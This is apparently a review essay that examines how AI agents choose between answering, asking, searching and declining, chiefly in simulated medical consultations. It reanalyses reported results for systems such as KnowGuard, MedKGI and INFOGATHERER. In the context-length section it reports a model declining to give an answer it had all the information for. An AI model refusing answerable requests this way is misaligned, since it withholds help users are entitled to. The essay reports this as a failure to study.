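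Baidya calls a gap recoverable if the user could plausibly fill it, for example by giving their years of service, and unrecoverable otherwise. In one test case, a user asked whether a confidentiality agreement prohibited reverse engineering of software, but the agreement didn't mention it. The user couldn't supply the missing information, and the system correctly declined to answer.

Whether a gap is recoverable also depends on where the agent can look. Another test question asked for Iceland's GDP, which the available documents didn't contain. Baidya counts declining as the correct response. An agent with web access could fill the same gap with one search.

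PassiveQA uses training examples to distinguish recoverable gaps from unrecoverable ones. Baidya built a knowledge graph from the documents in four question-answering datasets. When a training question called for asking the user and mentioned something missing from the graph, Baidya added a placeholder for it and connected the placeholder to the nearest entity. A placeholder near a new question suggests a recoverable gap, while a question that matches nothing in the graph suggests an unrecoverable one. Baidya then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 9,000 examples to choose between answering, asking and declining.

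Two of the errors show how this can fail. On the Iceland question, the graph contained the country's location and nickname, so the model treated the topic as covered and the system made up a GDP figure. In the other case, the model asked for clarification about whether a company could share confidential information with its employees, even though the contract already settled this. A placeholder from a different question about the same text had made it look as if information was missing.

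On 5,218 test questions, the trained model had a macro F1 score of 55.6%. F1 combines precision (how often the model was right when it chose an action) with recall (how often it chose the action when it should have), and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three actions. The model scored 71.2% on answering, 63.4% on declining and only 32.6% on asking. It declined in 58.1% of the cases where it should have, compared with 13.3% for Baidya's best untrained system, which used search scores and hand-written rules.

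There are several reasons to be cautious about this comparison:

- Baidya tested the untrained systems on a different set of 900 questions, with equal numbers for each action.
- The trained model received the list of missing facts as part of its input, and Baidya's procedure always left that list empty when the right action was to answer. Any entry on the list therefore gave away that answering was wrong. A real agent would have to draw up the list without knowing the right action.
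- The abstract credits the trained model with a hallucination rate of 33.8%, but the results give that figure for the rule-based system.

The model also did much worse in longer conversations, choosing the right action for only 25.6% of multi-turn questions, compared with 78.4% of single-turn ones. Picking one of the three actions at random would be right a third of the time. Baidya attributes the drop to a 512-token limit on the input, which often cut off the earlier turns. Whatever the cause, the test provides little evidence that PassiveQA can keep its lists up to date as a user replies, which is the main reason to have them.

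### Choosing which gap to fill first

When several facts are missing, PassiveQA asks about the one closest in meaning to what the user has already mentioned. The user may well know the answer, but that answer may not help. *MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) chooses the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis.

They measure uncertainty with the same entropy formula as semantic entropy, applied to the probabilities of the candidate diagnoses. The expected information from asking about a symptom is

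entropy now − (P(yes) × entropy after yes + P(no) × entropy after no).

Suppose COVID and flu are equally likely, so the entropy is 0.693. If 90% of patients with either disease have a fever, asking about fever leaves the probabilities, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. Suppose also that 80% of COVID patients lose their sense of smell, but only 10% of flu patients do. If the agent asks about smell, the chance of a yes is 45%. A yes raises the probability of COVID to 0.89 and lowers the entropy to 0.349, while a no lowers the probability to 0.18 and the entropy to 0.474. The expected entropy after asking is 0.45 × 0.349 + 0.55 × 0.474 = 0.418. Asking about smell therefore lowers the entropy by 0.693 − 0.418 = 0.275 on average, so the agent should ask about smell rather than fever.

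In MedKGI, a language model proposes a short list of diagnoses. The system matches them to a public medical knowledge graph, collects the symptoms linked to each one and calculates how much information each symptom would provide on average. After each reply, it updates a structured patient record and repeats the process.

The graph records which symptoms belong to a disease but not how common they are, so Wang and colleagues treat all of a disease's symptoms as equally likely. If the graph lists 20 symptoms for flu, each gets a probability of 5%, including fever. If it lists only five for another disease, each gets 20%. So the choice of question can depend on how thoroughly someone catalogued a disease. The starting probabilities come from similarity between embeddings of disease and symptom names, so they don't reflect how common a disease is either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that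 their assumptions about symptoms may lead to poor questions when diseases differ mainly in their combinations of symptoms.

Even with these rough numbers, MedKGI did well in simulated consultations based on medical exam questions. Using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it diagnosed 69.81% of patients correctly in an average of 9.11 rounds, while MediQ diagnosed 61.32% correctly in 13.80 rounds. The percentages fit a test of 106 patients, so the difference is nine patients and could be due to chance. In other tests, the advantage in accuracy disappeared. With Llama 3.1 8B on Chinese exam cases, MedKGI scored 60.26% and MediQ 60.93%. The reduction in rounds was more consistent, and MedKGI used the fewest rounds of any method in every test.

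The choice of symptom affects the result. When Wang and colleagues replaced the calculation with a random choice from the graph, accuracy fell to 31.13% and consultations lasted almost the full 20 rounds. Asking about the symptoms with the most links in the graph gave 47.17%. Removing the graph gave 44.34%, so a graph with randomly chosen questions was worse than no graph. But these figures probably exaggerate what the graph adds, because AgentClinic, the simpler simulated doctor from which Wang and colleagues adapted their setup, scored 59.43% without one.

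### When the evidence is too vague for a probability

A medical text may state only that a symptom "may indicate" flu or COVID. To use that statement, MedKGI's approach needs a probability for each disease, but any split between the two would be a guess. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) instead uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them.

The system's belief adds up to 1, as with ordinary probabilities. It can assign a share of that belief, called mass, to a single diagnosis, a pair, or the full set. Mass on the full set means the system has no idea which diagnosis is right. Suppose a patient has a sore throat and a cough, and the candidates are allergy, flu and COVID. The first column of figures in the table gives invented starting masses. The other two show how they change if the patient then reports either a loss of smell or itchy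 eyes.

| Possible diagnoses | At first | After loss of smell | After itchy eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Allergy | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Flu or COVID | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Any of the three | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

To combine old and new evidence, the system multiplies each old mass by each new one and assigns the product to the diagnoses the two sets share. If loss of smell puts 0.8 on COVID and 0.2 on "any of the three", COVID keeps its original 0.20 and gains 0.50 × 0.8 from "flu or COVID" and 0.30 × 0.8 from "any of the three", for a total of 0.84.

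Itchy eyes, which put 0.6 on allergy and 0.4 on "any of the three", conflict with the earlier evidence. That evidence put 0.20 on COVID and 0.50 on "flu or COVID", neither of which includes allergy, so the conflicting mass is 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.42. The system uses Yager's rule, which moves this mass to "any of the three", so contradictory evidence leaves the system less certain. Dempster's original rule would instead discard the conflicting mass and scale up the rest.

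To decide whether to stop, the system divides each set's mass equally among the diagnoses in that set. At first, COVID gets 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.55. After the loss of smell, it gets 0.84 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.91, which passes the threshold of 0.85, so the system answers. After the itchy eyes, COVID and allergy tie at 0.36, so the system asks another question. If no diagnosis reaches the threshold within 15 turns, the system declines to answer.

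The masses also distinguish two kinds of doubt that a single confidence score would merge. Nonspecificity is high when belief rests on large sets because the evidence hasn't narrowed things down. Discord is high when belief is spread over competing answers. For a mass m(A) on a set of |A| diagnoses, the two are

nonspecificity = Σ m(A) ln(2^|A| − 1)

discord = −Σ m(A) ln m(A).

Two different assignments of mass can give each of the three diagnoses a probability of one third. If all the mass is on "any of the three", nonspecificity is ln 7 = 1.95 and discord is 0. If a third of the mass is on each single diagnosis, nonspecificity is 0 and discord is ln 3 = 1.10. In the example, loss of smell reduces nonspecificity from 1.13 to 0.23, while itchy eyes raise it to 1.27.

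The system uses these measures to choose its questions. A language model reads relevant documents and builds a network that connects the possible answers to facts the user could supply, such as symptoms. For each fact not yet covered, the system calculates how much the possible replies would reduce nonspecificity, weighting each reply by its probability. Once nonspecificity is low, it tries to reduce discord instead. Each reply updates the relevant fact in the network, and the change carries through to the possible answers.

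The evaluation used 1,273 medical exam cases and 211 questions from US bar exams, with a language model playing the patient or client. With GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, *INFOGATHERER* compares the full system with a version of MediQ and with a variant that uses ordinary probabilities but is otherwise the same:

| Method | Medical success | Medical turns | Legal success | Legal turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
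| MediQ version | 59.1% | 10.7 | 27.2% | 9.4 |
| Ordinary probabilities | 67.5% | 8.3 | 61.3% | 6.2 |
| Full system | 69.3% | 7.4 | 66.5% | 5.9 |

Without Dempster-Shafer theory, the system keeps 8.4 of its 10.2 percentage points of improvement over MediQ in medicine and 34.1 of 39.3 in law. Building a network of relevant facts and choosing questions from it therefore appears to matter more than how the system represents doubt. The legal baseline is also suspiciously weak, since guessing among the four options would get 25% right. The success rate counts both wrong answers and refusals as failures, so it doesn't measure whether the system declined in the right cases.

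Outside sources may not always be necessary. In another comparison, a language model wrote the reference documents itself, and medical success rose from 69.3% to 74.6%. Legal success fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.1%, and legal consultations took over two turns longer. For common medical knowledge, a model may already know the relevant facts and mainly need a procedure that makes it set them out and check them against the case. That explanation wouldn't apply to a rare side effect the model had never learned about.

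### What can still fall outside the list

The four systems differ in where they look for gaps and in what they accept as enough evidence:

| System | Source of possible gaps | What ends the questioning | Can it decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowGuard | Facts from WHO guidelines | The doctor model's judgement | No |
| PassiveQA | Lists of missing facts and placeholders in a graph | The trained model's choice | Yes |
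| MedKGI | Symptoms of the diagnoses a model proposes | An unchanged list of diagnoses, or 20 rounds | No |
| *INFOGATHERER* | Facts a model extracts from documents | A probability of 0.85, or 15 turns | Yes, after 15 turns |

Any of these systems can miss a gap that its source doesn't cover. If a patient has pancreatitis but MedKGI's language model never proposes it, the system won't compare the symptoms of pancreatitis with those of other diseases, and its list of diagnoses may stop changing without including the right one. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this by having the doctor model look for evidence against its current diagnosis before it finishes. The tests of *INFOGATHERER* avoid the problem by giving the system answer options that include the correct one, which a doctor seeing a real patient wouldn't have.

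Explicit records also depend on the language model's judgement. In *INFOGATHERER*, a model decides how much mass each passage justifies, so the threshold of 0.85 is only as reliable as those decisions. But each judgement is small and recorded, so a doctor could look at the network and object that a passage doesn't support the mass placed on COVID. It is harder to challenge an overall confidence rating in this way.

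### Why the cause of the gap matters

An agent that recognises its doubt still has to work out what would resolve it. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three causes of doubt, each with its own remedy. With the question about redundancy pay, the agent may lack the text of the law, in which case it should search, or the user's length of service, in which case it should ask. It may also have both and still apply the rule wrongly, which step-by-step reasoning or a stronger model might fix.

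The ConfuseBench benchmark has 650 cases from five datasets covering general questions, expert and technical help, and the use of software tools. To find out why a model failed, the researchers varied the documents it received and the clarity of the question. If it failed with all the right documents, they attributed the failure to limited ability. If it succeeded with those documents but failed when some were missing, they attributed the failure to a missing document. If it failed on a vague version of a question but succeeded after a clarification, they attributed the failure to ambiguity. They then asked models to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning step by step.

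The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the cause in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o in 49%. Always choosing "ambiguous" would have been right in 38%, and the models came close to doing that. GPT-4o recognised 76% of the ambiguous requests but only 19% of the missing documents and 20% of the cases beyond its ability. Llama 3 70B recognised 97% of the ambiguous requests but only 2% of the cases beyond its ability. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't represent current systems.

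In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, but the search returns a document about London classes. The model asks whether the user means London. It should have searched again, because the request was clear and the document was about the wrong city. An agent that makes this mistake wastes a turn and may lead the user to doubt a clear question.

This tendency to ask seems to contradict Su and Cardie's finding that models almost never seek clarification, but the difference probably comes from the setup. Su and Cardie just gave models the questions, and the models answered. Liu and colleagues used cases that the model couldn't answer correctly as they stood and had it choose a remedy, without the option of answering straight away. A model may rarely ask for clarification on its own but still identify the user's wording as the problem when it has to name one.

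KnowGuard avoids part of this difficulty by searching in every round, regardless of why the doctor model is uncertain, so the model only has to choose between asking the patient a question and making a diagnosis. If the model lacks reference knowledge, the search may supply it without another question to the patient. But if the model has all the facts and can't work out the diagnosis, the system offers only more evidence and more questions.

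Liu and colleagues found that models did better when they first wrote down the follow-up question they would need answered, and then judged the cause from that question:

- If it has one factual answer, such as which yoga classes exist in New York, the agent should search.
- If several answers would be reasonable, as with "Which city are you referring to?", it should ask the user.
- If it merely repeats the original request, the model probably hasn't understood the problem and should reason further.

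To tell the first two apart in difficult cases, the researchers gave the model a made-up answer to its follow-up question and asked it for a different answer. If the made-up answer is "New York", a model can easily suggest London as another city the user might mean. But if the question is a factual one it can't answer, it tends to repeat the made-up answer.

This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 61% and also improved the other five models, including Qwen2.5-72B, which rose from 55% to 60%. The quality of the follow-up question also matters. Liu and colleagues trained the small Qwen2.5-7B to write better ones, rewarding questions that led to a correct answer after a real search or a simulated user's reply. GPT-4o judged the cause as accurately from these questions as from its own. It was still wrong in about four cases out of ten, and a wrong judgment can lead the agent to search again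 for something that only the user knows.

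## Did investigation beat self-assessment in the KnowGuard tests?

Under matching conditions, KnowGuard was more accurate than every self-assessing system that Dang and colleagues compared it with. Its lead ranged from about 1 to almost 18 percentage points, depending on the baseline and the dataset. The tests don't show how much of the lead came from the medical guidelines and how much from what the patient told the system.

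### The test

The benchmark has 3,061 cases from three collections of medical questions: MedQA (licensing-exam questions), CRAFT-MD, and AfriMed-QA (a pan-African set covering many specialties). The interactive versions are called ioMEDQA, ioCRAFT-MD and ioAFRIMEDQA. As in MediQ, a doctor model questions a simulated patient. Every system used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the doctor.

The doctor model writes a diagnosis in its own words, without the answer options it would get in MediQ, and another language model judges it. If the original question had options, the judge picks the one closest in meaning to the diagnosis. The judge isn't given the question or the correct answer, which keeps it from favouring the right option, but this method can give credit for vague diagnoses. If the doctor model writes "a viral infection" and only one option is a viral disease, the judge will probably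 pick that option.

Dang and colleagues measured accuracy and the average number of turns. No system could decline to give a diagnosis, so coverage was always 100%. An accuracy of 73% therefore means a wrong diagnosis in 27% of cases.

Four of the five baselines rely on self-assessment. "Basic" simply asks or answers at each turn, while "Binary Decision", "Numerical Score" and "Scale Rating" use the same kinds of confidence judgement as MediQ: yes-or-no, numerical and described. The fifth, "Long Context", reads whole medical documents. All except Basic also ran with the two enhancements from MediQ, written reasons and repeated confidence judgements. Averaged over the three datasets, the results were:

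| System | Accuracy | Turns | Enhanced accuracy | Enhanced turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.5% | 8.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Numerical Score | 58.4% | 2.2 | 61.4% | 4.1 |
| Binary Decision | 64.2% | 8.2 | 69.2% | 13.0 |
| Scale Rating | 64.2% | 5.0 | 64.4% | 5.7 |
| Long Context | 58.4% | 2.8 | 58.3% | 2.6 |
| KnowGuard | 68.7% | 5.2 | 73.1% | 5.7 |

### Where the headline figures come from

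In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, Dang and colleagues report that KnowGuard improved accuracy by 3.93% and saved 7.27 turns on average. Both figures come from the comparison with the enhanced version of Binary Decision:

- accuracy: 73.09 − 69.16 = 3.93 percentage points
- turns: 13.01 − 5.74 = 7.27

Binary Decision is a reasonable choice for the accuracy comparison because it was the most accurate baseline, but it also took by far the most turns. The enhanced Scale Rating needed 5.71 turns, so KnowGuard did not save any turns compared with it.

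The accuracy gain was also uneven. It was 8.65 points on ioAFRIMEDQA, 1.95 on ioCRAFT-MD and 1.20 on ioMEDQA, so the African questions account for nearly three quarters of the three gains combined.

The two smaller gains could be due to chance. On ioMEDQA, KnowGuard scored 74.12 ± 0.57 and Binary Decision 72.92 ± 1.47. The table's caption doesn't explain the ± figures. If they are standard errors and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

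√(0.57² + 1.47²) = 1.58,

which is larger than the gain itself. On ioCRAFT-MD the same calculation gives 1.67, not much less than the gain of 1.95. On ioAFRIMEDQA it gives 3.55, so the gain there is about 2.4 times its standard error and harder to put down to chance. If the ± figures are instead standard deviations across repeated runs, all three gains are more certain than this.

### Comparing consultations of equal length

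Scale Rating is a better baseline for testing investigation because it asks about as many questions as KnowGuard. Without the enhancements, the two compare as follows:

| Dataset | Scale Rating | Turns | KnowGuard | Turns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ioAFRIMEDQA | 63.06 ± 2.34 | 5.11 | 68.70 ± 1.77 | 5.26 | 5.64 |
| ioMEDQA | 64.23 ± 1.53 | 5.15 | 70.98 ± 1.98 | 5.41 | 6.75 |
| ioCRAFT-MD | 65.40 ± 1.19 | 4.83 | 66.47 ± 1.47 | 4.89 | 1.07 |

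The gain on ioCRAFT-MD is smaller than either system's ± figure, so it may be noise. The other two gains are substantial, and KnowGuard used at most a quarter of a turn more for them. With the enhancements, the gains grow to 11.84, 8.60 and 5.62 points, again with almost the same average number of turns. KnowGuard therefore has a bigger accuracy lead over the baseline that uses a similar number of turns than over the baseline in the headline comparison.

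This is good evidence that the whole system works better than Scale Rating, but there are two possible reasons. The guidelines may have prompted better questions, so that five replies from the patient contained more useful facts. Or the guidelines may have helped GPT-4 interpret facts that Scale Rating also had.

### Tuned weights and untuned baselines

Dang and colleagues set KnowGuard's weights using trials on the same three datasets as the main comparison, and the chosen weights give exactly the accuracies reported there. Choosing settings by their scores on the test cases tends to overstate a system's accuracy, because some settings score well by luck.

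Results from the ten alternative settings in the trials show how much this could matter. Accuracy averages 70.8% across the ten, which would cut the lead over the enhanced Binary Decision from 3.93 points to 1.6. On ioMEDQA, all ten score below Binary Decision. The lead over the enhanced Scale Rating would still be 6.4 points.

Some of the results look like noise, although Dang and colleagues interpret the trials as evidence that the method is robust. For example, without a bonus for facts about the patient's population group, accuracy on ioAFRIMEDQA was 72.60%. It was 70.25% with a multiplier of 1.10, 73.20% with 1.15 and 71.22% with 1.20. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus should hurt and a slightly larger one help. Accuracy also falls, rises and falls again on the other two datasets. Variation of about two points is as large as the two smaller gains over Binary Decision.

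The self-assessing baselines may not have been tuned as much as KnowGuard was. When Li and colleagues introduced the numerical and described scales in MediQ, they called the threshold for answering "arbitrary". Numerical Score stopped after about two turns in the KnowGuard tests, and a higher threshold would have made it ask more questions.

With newer models, a numerical threshold can do well. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines*, Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues (2026) ran MediQ consultations with two open-weight models, Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. A numerical threshold was the strongest hand-made rule for both, with accuracies of 71.1% and 76.4%. These cases had answer options, so the percentages aren't comparable with KnowGuard's, but the ranking of the baselines depends on the model.

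Sviridov and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the consultation program many times and kept the versions that scored best. For Qwen, accuracy rose to 73.6% while the doctor model used less than half as many tokens. The program that achieved this tracks the evidence for each answer option and, when it needs a fallback question, asks about the option with the least support. A self-assessing system with better questions and a better stopping rule might therefore achieve some of the gains that KnowGuard gets from its graph.

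### What the ablation separates

The ablation, in which Dang and colleagues removed KnowGuard's components one after another, gave these accuracies and average turns:

| Version | ioAFRIMEDQA | ioMEDQA | ioCRAFT-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 73.20%, 5.30 | 74.12%, 5.40 | 71.96%, 6.51 |
| Without the population bonus | 72.60%, 7.03 | 74.29%, 6.53 | 71.92%, 6.53 |
| Also without evidence ranking | 66.22%, 2.69 | 70.66%, 3.24 | 68.92%, 3.31 |
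| Text evidence only, no graph triplets | 66.02%, 3.33 | 64.79%, 3.25 | 62.73%, 3.30 |
| No retrieved evidence | 63.06%, 5.11 | 64.23%, 5.15 | 65.40%, 4.83 |

The population bonus hardly affects accuracy but seems to shorten consultations. Ranking raises accuracy by 6.38, 3.63 and 3.00 points, but it also adds 4.34, 3.29 and 3.22 turns, so the gain may come from the patient's extra replies.

Comparing two baselines, Numerical Score and Scale Rating, gives a rough estimate of how much each extra turn adds to accuracy. Both use GPT-4 without outside evidence. Without enhancements, Scale Rating asked 2.8 more questions on average than Numerical Score and was 5.8 points more accurate, or about 2 points per extra turn. Ranking gained about 1.2 points per extra turn, so the patient's additional replies could account for its whole gain.

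Some evidence counts against that reading. Binary Decision asked three more questions than Scale Rating and was no more accurate, so extra turns don't always help. Dang and colleagues also report that KnowGuard's accuracy kept improving in longer conversations, while the self-assessing systems gained less and less from additional turns. Ranked evidence may make the later questions more useful, in which case the extra turns are part of how ranking helps.

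Other studies confirm how much case facts alone matter. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave two models growing portions of each patient's information, from a single exchange or sentence up to the full case, and accuracy rose roughly linearly on three datasets. *MedClarify* (2026) reports tests on 129 MediQ cases with most details hidden. Accuracy was 26.0% without questions, 41.2% with questions chosen by a rule of thumb, and 46.1% with questions chosen for the information they were likely to provide. With the complete case, it was 50.4%.

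The ablation isolates the graph's effect more cleanly. Adding triplets to the text evidence raised accuracy from 64.79% to 70.66% on ioMEDQA and from 62.73% to 68.92% on ioCRAFT-MD, while the number of turns changed by no more than 0.01. Extra turns therefore can't explain those gains of about six points. On ioAFRIMEDQA, accuracy rose by only 0.20 points, though consultations were 0.64 turns shorter. However, the ablation compares two systems that both investigate, so it doesn't directly test investigation against self-assessment.

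The last row should provide that comparison, but its figures are for Scale Rating without the enhancements, while the top row matches KnowGuard with them. The final step therefore seems to remove the written reasons and repeated judgements as well as the evidence. The mistake has little effect on accuracy, because Scale Rating with the enhancements scored 61.36%, 65.52% and 66.34%, less than two points from the last row on each dataset. Compared with these scores, text evidence raised accuracy by 4.66 points on the African questions but lowered it by 0.73 on ioMEDQA and 3.61 on ioCRAFT-MD. Averaged over the three datasets, text evidence made almost no difference to accuracy, though consultations with it were two to three turns shorter.

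Another figure is probably a misprint. The full system takes 6.51 turns on ioCRAFT-MD in the main results and the ablation, but 5.51 in the trials of different weights. The lower figure is more likely, because the other settings in those trials took between 5.29 and 5.51 turns. It would also mean that the population bonus saves about one turn on ioCRAFT-MD, much as it does on the other datasets. KnowGuard's average would fall from 5.74 turns to 5.40, which would slightly strengthen the case for it.

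### Self-assessment with medical evidence

KnowGuard's doctor model still judges for itself whether the evidence is enough, so a natural comparison is with MedConf, another self-assessing system that can consult medical sources, built by Ren and colleagues. MedConf makes a diagnosis, retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical literature, textbooks and Wikipedia, and turns them into a list of symptoms rated by importance. It then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and bases its confidence on those labels.

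In simulated consultations, MedConf diagnosed 36% of patients correctly, the same as a system that simply stated its confidence. But MedConf averaged 17.84 utterances, compared with 25.04 for the simpler system. An utterance is one message from either side, so MedConf's consultations were shorter by between three and four exchanges. The percentages and averages are consistent with a test of only 50 patients, which would be too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy.

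Retrieval also made MedConf's confidence more informative. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.670 for Llama 3.1 on one dataset. Ren and colleagues' main comparison gives 0.722 for what appears to be the same setup, so the true drop may be only half as large. Outside evidence mainly helped the system stop sooner in this test, whereas in KnowGuard's tests against Scale Rating it raised accuracy without shortening the consultation.

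### Would a newer model still need the guidelines?

GPT-4 was already an old model when the preprint appeared. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and because WHO guidelines are public, the models may have learned much of the guidelines' content in training.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, on 150 to 200 MedQA questions with and without a public medical knowledge graph. The graph changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction, which was within the margins of error. On questions about invented diseases and drugs, which no model could have learned about, the same graph search raised accuracy from about 22% to nearly 100%. Both researchers work for the maker of the graph database they used, a company with an interest in the second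 result but not the first.

In one real example, the models matched a recently approved drug to the rare blood cancer it treats in only one of 12 attempts. The drug's name gives no hint of its use. With access to the graph, the models answered correctly. This fits Dang and colleagues' report that KnowGuard's advantage is particularly large for rare diseases.

Graph triplets added six points to KnowGuard but brought no significant benefit in the MedQA test, although the cases came from the same source. GPT-4's age is a weak explanation for the difference, because GPT-4.1 nano, which scored only 71.3% alone, didn't benefit significantly either. A more likely explanation is that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru supplied the complete case from the start. Their models had nothing to ask, so the graph could only supply medical facts, whereas in KnowGuard it could also suggest questions. If most of the benefit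 comes from suggesting questions, investigation may remain useful to a model that already knows the guidelines.

### What changed in the published version

In the abstract published at ICLR 2026, Dang and colleagues still report an accuracy gain of 3.93% but no longer claim to save 7.27 turns. Instead, they say consultations averaged 5.74 turns, a figure still based on 6.51 turns for ioCRAFT-MD.

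A summary on the website Paper Notes describes additions to the version that Dang and colleagues published, including two more baselines, temperature scaling and a conformal threshold. These baselines were so cautious that they often reached a limit of 12 rounds. If this limit applied to every system, Binary Decision could not have averaged 13.01 turns, which might explain why the claim disappeared.

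According to the summary, KnowGuard without enhancements had an expected calibration error of 0.050 to 0.065, compared with 0.135 to 0.141 for Scale Rating. Its Brier scores were also better, at 0.236, 0.219 and 0.216 on the African, MedQA and CRAFT-MD cases. The summary misreports one of the accuracy comparisons, so these figures should be read with some caution.

If the reported figures are right, KnowGuard's confidence matches its overall accuracy well but does little to identify its mistakes. On the African questions it was right 68.7% of the time. Stating 68.7% for every diagnosis would have produced a Brier score of 0.687 × 0.313 = 0.215, better than its actual 0.236. Stating its average accuracy every time would also have scored better on ioMEDQA, but slightly worse on ioCRAFT-MD. This may be partly because KnowGuard diagnoses only once it is fairly confident, so its final ratings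 are all similar. That would make it hard to use them to pick out the diagnoses a human doctor should check.

### What the tests leave out

As in MediQ, the simulated patients are more reliable than real ones. Dang and colleagues describe KnowGuard as a research prototype not intended for clinical use. They tested it only with GPT-4, so its advantage could be larger or smaller with the models of late 2026.

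The measures also don't capture whether the system stopped at the right moment. A correct diagnosis after five turns counts the same whether the decisive fact came up in the second turn or the fifth. The tests don't cover declining to give a diagnosis either, even though some patients' records may not support one. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) raises the related objection that KnowGuard, MediQ and similar systems either need extra resources or use scores whose threshold doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate.

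Most importantly for the comparison, no self-assessing baseline had the same ranked evidence and the same number of turns as KnowGuard.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would fix the number of questions at, say, five, use the same model and enhancements throughout, and vary when the model can see the guidelines:

| Version | Guidelines while asking | Guidelines while diagnosing |
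|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

Versions A and C can share conversations, as can B and D, because each pair differs only at the final diagnosis. The difference between A and B measures whether the guidelines lead to better questions, and the difference between A and C measures whether they help the model interpret the same replies. For example, if a patient has pancreatitis caused by an HIV drug, version B might ask about tablets because the guidelines mention the link, but it would have to recognise the link's importance from memory when making the diagnosis. Version C would have the guidelines at that point, but might never have asked about tablets.

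Such a test would be precise enough with all 3,061 cases. If exactly one of the two versions were right on a fifth of the cases, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about 1.6 points.

The stopping rule needs a separate test. The researchers could continue every consultation to ten questions and record a diagnosis and a confidence rating after each reply. They could then apply different stopping rules to the same conversations, with thresholds set so that each rule averages the same number of turns, and compare accuracy. They could also count how often a rule kept asking after the model had already reached the right diagnosis. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) uses a similar setup for MediQ cases, in which the doctor model selects up to ten questions from a stored set.

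To test whether the systems would decline to make a diagnosis, the researchers would have to delete the decisive fact from some patients' records, so that no question could reveal it, and let every system end the consultation without a diagnosis.

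## Why can reading whole documents make the decision worse?

Long Context, a baseline in the KnowGuard tests, also investigates, but it reads whole medical documents instead of searching a graph. It stopped asking questions after two to three turns and scored only 57% to 60% on the three datasets. Dang and colleagues blame information overload, in which too much material or unsorted material makes a decision worse.

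### Overload or early stopping?

A model that stops after two or three turns misses most of the patient's details, whatever else it reads. The Numerical Score baseline gives an idea of how much this hurts the decision, because it stopped about as early and read no documents. The last row of the table is the version from the KnowGuard ablation with retrieved guideline text but no triplets or ranking.

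| System | ioAFRIMEDQA | ioMEDQA | ioCRAFT-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical Score, no documents | 54.25%, 1.72 turns | 61.74%, 2.51 turns | 59.35%, 2.42 turns |
| Long Context, whole documents | 57.45%, 2.01 turns | 59.95%, 3.23 turns | 57.88%, 3.23 turns |
| Retrieved text only | 66.02%, 3.33 turns | 64.79%, 3.25 turns | 62.73%, 3.30 turns |

Numerical Score and Long Context both average 58.4%, so the documents had no visible benefit. KnowGuard without enhancements scored about 10 points higher and took 2.4 more turns. At the earlier rough estimate of 2 points per extra turn, stopping earlier would explain about half of the gap.

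It can't explain the last row. On ioMEDQA and ioCRAFT-MD, the version with retrieved text stopped at almost the same point as Long Context and was 4.8 points more accurate on both. That version probably also had the written reasons and repeated judgements, but adding those to Long Context changed its accuracy by less than a point. The two systems may have drawn on different documents, so this is only moderate evidence that reading whole documents itself lowered accuracy.

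Reading may also cause the early stopping, since unranked evidence shortened consultations in the KnowGuard ablation and ranking lengthened them again.

A doctor model that retrieves an entire HIV guideline for the patient with abdominal pain might overlook the one sentence that links NRTIs to pancreatitis, or use a similar sentence about another drug instead. Even if it finds the right sentence, the length of the input might weaken its reasoning. The guideline might also be so thorough that the model treats the case as complete, although no guideline lists the tablets this patient takes.

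### Does length do harm on its own?

The decline in accuracy on long inputs is often called "context rot", after *Context Rot* (2025), a report on 18 models by Chroma, a company that sells database software for retrieval. In *CL-bench* (2026), most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of material, but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. Tasks with more material may also be harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

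In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems without changing the task, by putting irrelevant essays between the evidence and the question. They separately asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

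Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space. In one example problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blank tokens before the question, the model worked out in its response that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and declined to give x3. This is over-abstention, because the model had all the information it needed to answer.

Du and colleagues then hid the filler from two open models while keeping the evidence just as far from the question. With 30,000 hidden tokens, both models still lost at least 7.9 points on every task.

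Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes what the hidden-filler test measures. Liu's models read a long text containing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and had to give the code. With neutral filler around the sentence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the same filler was hidden, its accuracy fell by 46 points. Hiding tokens leaves long gaps between the visible ones. Models never encounter such gaps in training, so the gaps may have caused the drop.

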